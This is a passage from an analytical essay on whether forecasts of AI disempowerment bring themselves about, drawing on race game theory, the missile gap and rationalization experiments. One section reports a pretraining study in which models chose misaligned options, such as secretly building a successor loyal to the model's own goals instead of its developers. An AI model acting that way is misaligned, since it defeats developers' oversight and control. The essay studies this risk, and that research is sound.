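A curve like the one with three accurate forecasts needs an explanation, because pessimism might make people try harder rather than give up. One possible reason they would give up is that holding back is worthwhile only if others do too. For example, two developers might each have to pause or race without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

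| This developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each developer likes a joint pause best, but a developer that pauses alone gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3.

Suppose each developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will pause. Pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both pause. Then a respected forecaster announces that nobody can stop the race, and each developer's confidence in the other drops to 60 per cent. Pausing is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race. The technology and the developers' preferences have not changed, but each developer ends up with 2 instead of 4, and the forecaster appears to have been right.

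This is an assurance game with the same structure as the run on Merton's bank. To prevent bank runs, the United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933. Savers no longer had to trust one another, because they would get their money back even if everyone else panicked. A treaty with inspections and penalties might similarly help AI developers by reducing how much they lose if they pause while a rival cheats.

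If the 3 in the table is changed to 5, a developer gains more by racing against a rival that has paused than by joining the pause. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from pausing because p cannot exceed 1. The developers are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and each races even if it is certain that the other will pause. The same forecast still cuts their confidence from 80 to 60 per cent, but it does not change what they do.

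Even in the assurance game, a forecast changes what the developers do only if it moves their confidence in each other across the two-thirds threshold. If confidence fell from 95 to 75 per cent, both would still pause, and if it fell from 50 to 30, they would have raced anyway. The threshold is harder to reach with more developers. With three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that both of a developer's rivals pause is only 64 per cent. If a single racer is enough to spoil a pause, confidence is then below the threshold even without a pessimistic forecast.

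### Which game describes the AI race?

The charge of self-fulfilling prophecy therefore depends partly on which game the developers are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side could easily break out and gain a decisive lead. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, doesn't find the example of nuclear deterrence reassuring. A country can build nuclear weapons and use them only to retaliate. But if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps it under control, Ash argues, the rival wins before anyone can respond.

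Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept much of this for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would let the first state to build it defeat even a nuclear power, and that states understand this and care above all about surviving. A state that was losing the race would then have good reason to attack the leader's data centres. If the leader finished anyway, it would have a system stronger than any army, and losing control of that system would threaten the leader's survival. Even if the system stayed under human control, the few people commanding it could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

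In their illustration, states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table has the last two payoffs the wrong way round for their argument.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is more than one in nine. A forecast that cut the state's confidence in its rival's restraint from 80 per cent to 60, or even to 20, would not change that choice. The state should race only if it is nearly sure that its rival will, which is roughly what people who call the race inevitable are telling it.

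These payoffs are invented, but they illustrate that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less trust states need to avoid it. Katzke and Futerman infer that far-from-perfect inspections could still support an agreement, especially because superintelligence would probably require enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites.

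They also describe a case in which a state does race. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5 per cent instead, it would hold back. A forecaster who changed this estimate could therefore change the decision.

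A RAND report puts the disagreement into a single inequality. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that the country that reaches AGI first gains A and the other gains B. If either country rushes, both suffer a cost c from the added danger. A country that proceeds carefully while its rival rushes has a chance x, below one half, of still getting there first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

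(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game, in which a careful pace by both is also stable, if the left side is smaller than c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. The left side is then 2. If the countries put the cost of rushing at 1, each will rush whatever the other does. If they put it at 3, each will proceed carefully as long as it is confident enough that the other will. So the report's title describes only one of its two results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

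The philosophy teacher who wrote *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out how large the risk has to be. Let W be the value of winning safely and D the harm if the winner loses control. Racing against a rival that has paused is a mistake if the probability of losing control exceeds

W ÷ (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of losing control is enough to cancel the expected benefit of trying to win. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One reader objected that winning might be worth much more to the people in charge than the post assumes. An elderly leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a choice between certain death and a very long life.

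The threshold also depends on whose risk people have in mind. A company that thinks itself unusually careful may put its own chance of losing control at 5 per cent and its rivals' at 30. On the same nine-to-one valuation, it would do better to race even if it was sure everyone else would stop. If every leading company thinks this way, each will see a prisoner's dilemma, although an outsider who judged them all equally dangerous would see an assurance game.

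Roussel and colleagues allow for differences in strength as well. One of them is Dung, whose argument for disempowerment by 2100 assumed that somebody would build the AI, and another is Aguirre, who campaigns against building it. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and measure the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

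- If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- If it is greater than that, each pauses even if the other races.

A forecast about what the other side will do can change the result only in the middle range. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the straggler races because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassuring the straggler that the leader intends to pause would not help, because that intention is what tempts the straggler to race.

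None of these writers has measured the payoffs. They mostly treat each country as a single player that moves once and faces no pressure from elections or shareholders. Abraham and colleagues also try a version in which countries choose again in every round and benefit from their progress until AGI arrives. In that version, a careful pace is easier to sustain if it brings larger benefits in the meantime than rushing does. But the writers largely agree that the game depends on how bad the players think losing control would be, and predictions of disempowerment can change that belief too.

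A person who says that AI will take over and that nobody can stop it gives developers a reason to fear the race and a reason to expect their rivals to continue it. The first favours pausing and the second favours racing. With the philosophy teacher's payoffs, in which winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a loss of control −9, a developer that sees a probability r of losing control should pause if its confidence that its rival will pause exceeds (1 − r) ÷ 9r. At a 12 per cent risk, it needs about 81 per cent confidence. Suppose it has only 70 per cent, so it races. Then a gloomy forecaster persuades it that the risk is 20 per cent and that its rival has only a 50 per cent chance of pausing. It now needs just 44 per cent confidence, so it pauses even though it trusts its rival less. If the forecaster had talked only about the rival, the developer would have kept racing.

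### Four channels

A prediction of disempowerment could help bring itself about in at least four ways, each of which depends on people holding a different belief.

In the games, a prediction of disempowerment can bring itself about by changing what rivals expect of each other. It has to reach the few people who decide how fast to build AI and lower their estimate of the chance that others will hold back. Showing that this has happened would require separating the influence of predictions from that of other evidence. For example, an executive who sees a competitor building a new data centre can infer that it intends to race without hearing any such prediction.

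Engineers may reason that if they turn down a job at an AI laboratory, somebody else will take it, and for any one engineer this is often true. Suppose a laboratory has ten vacancies and thirty qualified applicants. If one applicant refuses on principle, the laboratory still fills every post, but if twenty-five refuse, five posts stay empty. Each applicant's belief that refusing is pointless is correct as long as most of the others share it. This differs from the game between developers because an engineer may enjoy the work and the salary whatever the other applicants do. Some would take the job even if they thought their refusal mattered, so a prediction has no effect on them.

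A prediction of disempowerment could make the public resigned. Voters who think nothing can be done will not ask for laws, and politicians will not pass them without that demand. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* describes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's argument that predictions are often "power plays", and that people in the technology industry call a future inevitable in order to end the conversation. If she is right, the prediction helps the industry most when listeners treat it like a weather forecast and forget that the speaker is helping to make it true. But listeners can also take offence. Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he told them that AI would become part of how work is done whatever path they chose.

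The last channel is the text used to train language models, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, much as later models picked up traces of Sydney from conversations that its users had posted. This would extend Merton's idea, because his prophecies work through people who believe them, while this channel does not require anyone to believe the prediction. Warnings could have this effect as much as boasts, because a model could learn the same behaviour from an essay written to prevent it. Researchers can test this channel more directly than the other three by training similar models with and without such text and comparing what they do.

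## What evidence is there that such predictions change behaviour?

The best evidence for any of the four channels comes from experiments in which researchers trained language models with and without text about misbehaving AI. The next best comes from experiments on public resignation, but most of those concern elections, tuition fees and traffic laws. The evidence about rival powers comes from one well-documented Cold War episode and from what officials say now. The only evidence about engineers is testimony. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they told one group of people that AI will inevitably disempower humanity, told another group something else, and compared what the two groups did next.

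### Models that read about bad AI

In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the risk that models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. He describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader proposed training a small model further on doom-laden essays and stories to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to mix such text into the ordinary writing on which a model is first trained. A model whose final training consists only of doom-laden essays will naturally sound like them. Mixing them in is closer to practice, because real models encounter these essays among large amounts of unrelated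 text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models that were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. Those systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

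The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

| What the model learned from | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
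|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the model choose the misaligned action less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have a harmful effect. But the filter removed technical papers and praise of AI as well as predictions of takeover, and the comparison therefore can't show which kind of text caused the effect.

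The third model is a more direct test, and it showed only a weak effect. The extra documents about bad AI raised its score by six points on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others. Each question has two answers, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and even the third model showed no overall preference for the bad option. The six-point rise could also be luck. Training one model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, which was too much for the researchers to repeat each run, so they don't know how far two models trained in the same way would differ. Luck is much less likely to explain the fall from 45 to 9 per cent in the fourth model.

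The amount of added text was also very large. In the main stage of training, the researchers added 5 billion tokens about AI behaving badly, equivalent to about 700,000 essays of 5,000 words (roughly 7,000 tokens each). There were nearly 2,800 documents, on average, for each test question covered. One more warning about AI takeover adds almost nothing by comparison, however many people read it.

Before releasing a model, companies train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. After Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, the model trained on text about bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But some of the harm survived when they saved the bad examples for the end of the first stage instead of spreading them throughout.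 The benefit of good examples also survived. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fourth model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the first model 34 per cent.

These models were too weak to work as agents, so the researchers could test only which written answer a model picked, not what it would do with a computer and several hours to work. The synthetic documents also described AI systems making particular choices, so an argument that competition will push people out of the economy might teach a model something quite different, or nothing.

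Even so, the experiment suggests that people don't have to stop publishing such warnings. If predictions of disempowerment do make models behave slightly worse, developers can filter them out of the training data or, apparently with more success, add accounts of AI behaving well. Adding those accounts lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points on average.

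### Making peace with what seems likely

People may also adjust to a future they expect. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read a forecast of the result, attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The researchers had made up five versions, ranging from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

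Republicans liked Bush better when they read that he would win, and the same was true of Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell and Bush slightly more as his rose, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. People who supported neither party did not change their ratings. If the forecasts had worked by making people follow the crowd, these uncommitted voters should have been the easiest to sway. Kay and colleagues concluded that people talk themselves into accepting an outcome only when it matters to them.

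People can also learn from an election forecast what other voters think, so Kay and colleagues ran a second study without that complication. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that tuition fees would rise or fall, by either a very large or a very small amount. Students disliked a large rise less, and liked a large cut more, when it seemed more likely. Small changes produced no such pattern.

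If people treat AI the same way, those who hear that disempowerment is probable will mind it less, but they won't necessarily give in to it. The students still much preferred a cut to a rise, and the researchers did not check whether those who expected a rise became less willing to protest against it.

Later experiments involving Kay, however, found that people's responses depended on whether a change was certain or only probable. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts believed lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. A third read that it would happen if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told that the change was certain favoured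 lower limits more, and those told that it was only probable favoured them less. Nearly all of the difference came from frequent drivers.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about the danger of using a phone while driving, and most of them also read about a plan to ban it, either in the United States or in India. Participants said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them if they had read that a US ban was certain, and more if they had read that officials might still reject it, even when the chance of rejection was small. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect.

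These two conditions resemble the inevitability claim and the conditional forecast. This evidence suggests that people who hear that AI will certainly take over their decisions will tend to accept it, while those who hear that this is very likely but that a vote could still prevent it will value their freedom more. A forecaster who rounds "95 per cent" up to "inevitable" would then change how people respond to the forecast as well as exaggerate it.

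The Stanford students did not rebel against an 80 per cent chance of higher fees, which seems to contradict this. One explanation is that psychologists expect reactance only when people feel their freedom is being restricted, and higher fees do not forbid anything. Also, Kay and colleagues compared likelier changes with less likely ones, whereas Laurin and colleagues compared people who expected a restriction with people who had heard of none. Losing any say in humanity's future is more like a restriction on freedom than a fee increase, so the later experiments are probably the better guide.

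These experiments are still a weak guide. Each group had only about 25 to 30 people, several results were close to the threshold for statistical significance, and participants only answered questions. Laurin and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not accept a restriction that is too sudden or abhorrent, even if it is certain to take effect. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on, and many people would surely put permanent rule by AI in the same category.

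Gradual displacement might not provoke the same disgust, because it would seldom look like a restriction. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. For example, a bank that lets software decide on loans will advertise quicker decisions, and customers may take years to notice that they can no longer argue with a manager.

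All these participants were reacting to a paragraph or two in a questionnaire. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin studied three real changes: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. The Association for Psychological Science summarises the results in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. San Franciscans surveyed just after the bottle ban began approved of it more than those surveyed a week earlier. After the smoking ban began, smokers reported having done a smaller share of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had said before. Within three days of the start of Trump's presidency, Americans viewed it more favourably than they had beforehand, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

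Many of these people must have known what was coming. If expecting a change were enough to reconcile people to it, their attitudes should not have shifted much on the day. Laurin's results therefore suggest that people would resign themselves to disempowerment more by living through it than by hearing predictions of it. This counts against expecting the public to rebel once the process is under way, but it also gives critics less reason to blame the forecasters. However, Laurin could not randomly assign people to experience an inauguration, so news coverage in the same few days might explain part of the change.

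The wider theory, that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair, is also in some doubt. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of attempts to repeat psychological studies. According to its entry on a related 2005 study by Kay and others, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, Kakimoto and colleagues tried to reproduce the predicted effects in Japan in 2026 and found none in either of two experiments. They did not repeat the studies of elections and tuition fees, so those results may still hold, but they are not settled.

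Climate change is in some ways a closer comparison, because people have been hearing for years that it is too late to stop it. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a test of 11 short messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of the consequences of warming produced the largest increase in people's willingness to share climate information on social media. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several reduced how much they did. This suggests that a frightening prediction can spread widely without getting people to make much effort. The study did not test fatalism, though, because the gloomy message did not include the claim that nothing could be done.

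### Public alarm about AI

Some critics say that predictions of catastrophe distract the public rather than make it resigned. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that harms such as automated weapons and surveillance become "background noise" while attention, money and regulation go to hypothetical future systems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge as it applies to the public. In online experiments, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and showed others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. In a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes gives the sample as 10,800 people and says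 they consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of catastrophe.

This large study refutes the simple idea that one fear pushes out another, at least in the minutes after people read a headline. It did not measure whether anyone felt resigned. It also doesn't answer the complaint about governments, because it is easier for a voter to hold two worries at once than for a small agency to run two investigations.

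The closest thing to an experiment on inevitability is a survey about jobs that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Participants read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten jobs. Three groups each read a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth read no date. People who thought the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who thought it was decades away. Menon called Americans' beliefs about the risk "stubborn".

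Menon and Zhang varied only the date, so their study can't show whether inevitability matters. That would have required a group who read that governments could prevent the job losses. Their participants hardly responded to a deadline two years away, so one more article calling AI unstoppable may not move people either. But participants may have disbelieved the early date, since few people in March 2024 had seen AI do a day of skilled work, and the same text might alarm more people now.

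American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread concern about AI and the pace of its development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults, and majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data reports that 73 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

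People who had fully accepted disempowerment would presumably not give these answers. But people can think AI is moving too fast without believing that anyone can slow it down, and these figures don't show how many think someone could. Laurin also warns that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition there will be afterwards. So the polls are evidence against the idea that predictions have already made the public indifferent, but we can learn little from them about whether people would act.

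Politicians may become resigned even if voters do not. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of recorded testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach argues that belief in AI's inevitability led Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, to call a pause unfeasible. That may be right, but a transcript shows the arguments a politician uses, not necessarily the ones that persuaded him. A senator who opposed a pause for other reasons would also find it convenient to call one impossible.

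### The missile gap and the race with China

The best-known case of a false belief about a rival feeding an arms race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The same kind of rocket could carry a warhead to the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

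The United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961 satellite photographs had convinced intelligence analysts that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers, and historians now think it had only a handful. By then Kennedy had already sped up missile production. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

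The missile gap comes close to Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans believed something false about Soviet missiles and acted on it, and their build-up gave the Soviet Union a reason to build the large force Americans had feared. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, so the belief cannot have been the only cause of its build-up. The air force wanted missiles, manufacturers wanted contracts, and Kennedy had promised a stronger defence. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to expand their force, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Historians cannot test how many missiles each side would have built without the belief in a missile gap.

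In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. They warned that it could start a race and make it harder for the supposed competitors to cooperate on safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since helped to trace how talk of a race with China spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen called the prospect of China winning global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". People who benefited from the story fairly clearly spread it. It is harder to show that the story changed policy, because that would require evidence about officials who might have favoured restraint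 if they had not heard it.

At least one senior official now reasons this way. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

His second remark makes the first more dangerous. A government playing the same assurance game as the two developers would need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would pause before it paused too. If it considered falling behind a disaster and valued pausing alone at −7 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 90 per cent confident. The worse a government thinks losing would be, the less doubt about its rival it takes to keep it racing, so a false report about that rival can do more harm.

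Expectations among the companies shifted the other way in the same month. Kevin Roose, then a New York Times columnist, described the change in a piece that Infobae published in Spanish as *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026). Many AI researchers had told him privately that they thought a slowdown was necessary to avoid a catastrophe, but few had dared to call for one publicly. When Amodei did, Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly echoed his concerns and some of his recommendations, although several of these men are bitter rivals.

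If people hide an opinion because they think they are alone in holding it, one prominent person can change what they expect of one another by voicing it. That may have happened here, which would mean that hopeless talk had been keeping the industry from cooperating. But Roose also mentions Coxon's resignation, new revelations about the attack on Hugging Face and rapid advances in AI. Any of these could have changed the executives' minds without Amodei's help.

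Agreeing with him also required little of anyone. In the Axios report, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Rival executives know this history too, so they probably give more weight to one another's data centres than to one another's speeches. That limits the effect of any speech, whether encouraging or fatalistic.

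### What people in the laboratories say

Teslo thought the laboratory employee who saw no way to stop superintelligence sounded resigned, as if somebody else had already decided what humans would be for. She insists that the belief is sincere and not "marketing hype". In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo told The New York Times that those who create AI have a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness". She was also the source of the report that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them.

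This is testimony from one observer who had recently arrived. It shows that some people in the industry feel helpless, but not how many, or whether any of them would behave differently if they didn't. Even if every engineer believed that AI was unstoppable, that would not show that predictions caused the belief or that the belief kept them at work.

Working on AI may lead people to believe that its development is inevitable. Kay and colleagues review research showing that people invent new reasons for choices they have already made, especially when those choices have unpleasant consequences. An engineer who earns a large salary for building something he thinks might kill everyone has a strong motive to find such a reason, and "nobody can stop it" is a comforting one. If he adopted the belief this way, it could still make it easier for him to stay, but it would not explain why he took the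 job.

Selection may also explain why so many people in San Francisco expect powerful AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz in the same post, claims that betting on a future of intelligent machines has been the best predictor of success for organisations in recent decades. He exaggerates, but people who expected powerful AI early have had more reason to join the industry and more chance to prosper in it. A visitor to San Francisco would therefore meet many of them even if no prediction had ever changed anyone's career.

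Some people in the AI industry respond to alarming predictions by trying to slow the industry down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. When Coxon left Anthropic the same week, he urged other researchers to follow him and to think about what the next few years would feel like, according to Fortune (2026).

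Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he did not announce that he was leaving. Both took the threat seriously, so fear of AI does not explain why only Coxon resigned. Coxon thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger believed it was trying its best.

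## Does naming competitive pressures help people to resist them?

Critics worry about how people will respond to hearing that competition is pushing them out of power, while defenders worry about what people will do if they aren't told. When a firm lets software approve its invoices, or a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, the people responsible want to save time and aren't thinking about giving up control of society. If thousands of such choices could add up to disempowerment, someone has to describe that combined effect before people can object to it.

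The defenders' argument has four steps:

1. Competitive pressure acts through many separate choices, each of them sensible for the person who makes it.
2. People who see only their own choice cannot see what all the choices add up to.
3. Only a description of the whole shows people where they could intervene.
4. Anyone who suppresses the description, even to prevent despair, therefore protects the pressure.

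Conclusion: people should describe the pressure openly.

Antibiotic resistance is an example. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a bad cough may help her patient and does no visible harm. People can see that a drug is losing its effect, and that doctors should keep another in reserve, only when laboratories pool results from many hospitals. Many doctors who know this still prescribe too freely, because the patient in front of them wants a prescription. Health services can use the pooled results to decide where to act, but the results give a single doctor little reason to change.

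The second step is too strong for some choices about AI. A manager who automates because a competitor has done so knows exactly why she is doing it, though she may not consider that the staff she replaced were also customers of other businesses. The conclusion also does not strictly follow, because the four steps show only that silence about competitive pressures does harm, and critics say that describing them does harm too. Which harm is greater depends largely on what people find they can do once they have the description.

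### What the description suggests

Kulveit and colleagues first propose better measurement, because an economy could look healthy by the usual statistics while people lost their influence over it. They would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. Few statisticians would think to collect these figures unless somebody had already described the problem, which supports the third step.

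Their next group of remedies limits AI's influence, for example by restricting what AI systems may own, but they expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". They also want to strengthen people's influence. One idea is an AI delegate that argues for a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Their last group is closer to a research programme on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines serving people. They admit nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

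In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the diagnosis but thinks the remedies fall well short. He asks what anyone would do if the measurements revealed a problem. An AI barred from owning assets could find a person to hold them on its behalf, and a human supervisor who cannot follow the decisions and slows everything down by arguing will soon lose the job. He adds that people who doubt humanity can coordinate to pause AI development should expect coordinating over its use to be far harder.

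An account of competitive pressures can sound hopeless, but it also suggests where to intervene. Millions of managers decide whether to use AI, while only a few companies can build the most capable systems. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough for a slowdown, including laboratory heads and national leaders. The list is short partly because it leaves out the shareholders, voters and rivals who limit what those people can do, but campaigners can still use it to decide whom to contact.

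In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) also use their account of the problem to propose remedies. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they compare AI to oil, and they fear that governments and companies that get their income from AI will have even less reason than oil-rich rulers to invest in ordinary people. They consider these incentives powerful but not irresistible. They reason that if people lose influence because nobody needs them, engineers should build technology that keeps people needed. They would also spread AI widely, make institutions more democratic, and develop defences against disasters such as engineered pandemics, which would give governments less reason to centralise control of AI.

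Drago and Laine oppose locking down the laboratories because they think central control is the most likely way to bring about the curse. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite fear, that if everyone can have powerful AI, competition will force people to let it act on its own. All three describe the same pressure but disagree about where to resist it. Drago and Laine also concede that people will eventually find it hard to compete economically, even with better tools, and will have to rely more on owning and directing AI. Owners need a state that protects their property, so this would leave people depending on a government that no longer needed their work.

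### Why people look away

Kulveit thinks people often avoid this difficulty by assuming that another part of society will solve it. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025), he describes people who expect the state to make up for lost economic power, culture and democratic institutions to restrain the state, and the economy or the state to correct culture. Each hope is reasonable alone, but each relies on a part of society that faces the same pressure. He has noticed this particularly among specialists, who know one part well and expect the solution to come from another.

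He also describes a "flinch", in which a researcher follows the argument and then turns to something more familiar, such as whether machines will ever give better massages than people. Other researchers say that future AI will either solve the problem or leave humanity doomed anyway. Kulveit replies that a powerful company or government will probably build that AI, after weaker systems have already reduced human influence within the organization. The AI might serve its owner faithfully and do nothing for anyone else.

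This is one man's account of his own conversations, and he ends by saying he does not know what is going on. Readers who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* offered more ordinary explanations. One had read the summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped there. Another thought researchers preferred more specific threats that they could start working on at once, and asked for detailed examples of how disempowerment might unfold. A third said that readers often agree with an idea but have no time to act on it.

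One reader who replied could not refute the argument. He knew of plenty to do about technical alignment but nothing to do about gradual disempowerment, and he noticed that this gave him an impulse to dismiss disempowerment so that he could carry on with alignment. Naming the pressure had affected his beliefs but not his plans. Keeping his plans may have been sensible, since he thought his alignment work was going well.

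### If it is fated, why call a doctor?

A description of the pressure is useless if the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Cicero sets out the ancient version of this idea, the lazy argument, in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

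According to Cicero, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that some things are fated together. Milo may be fated to wrestle at the Olympic games, but it is absurd to say he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

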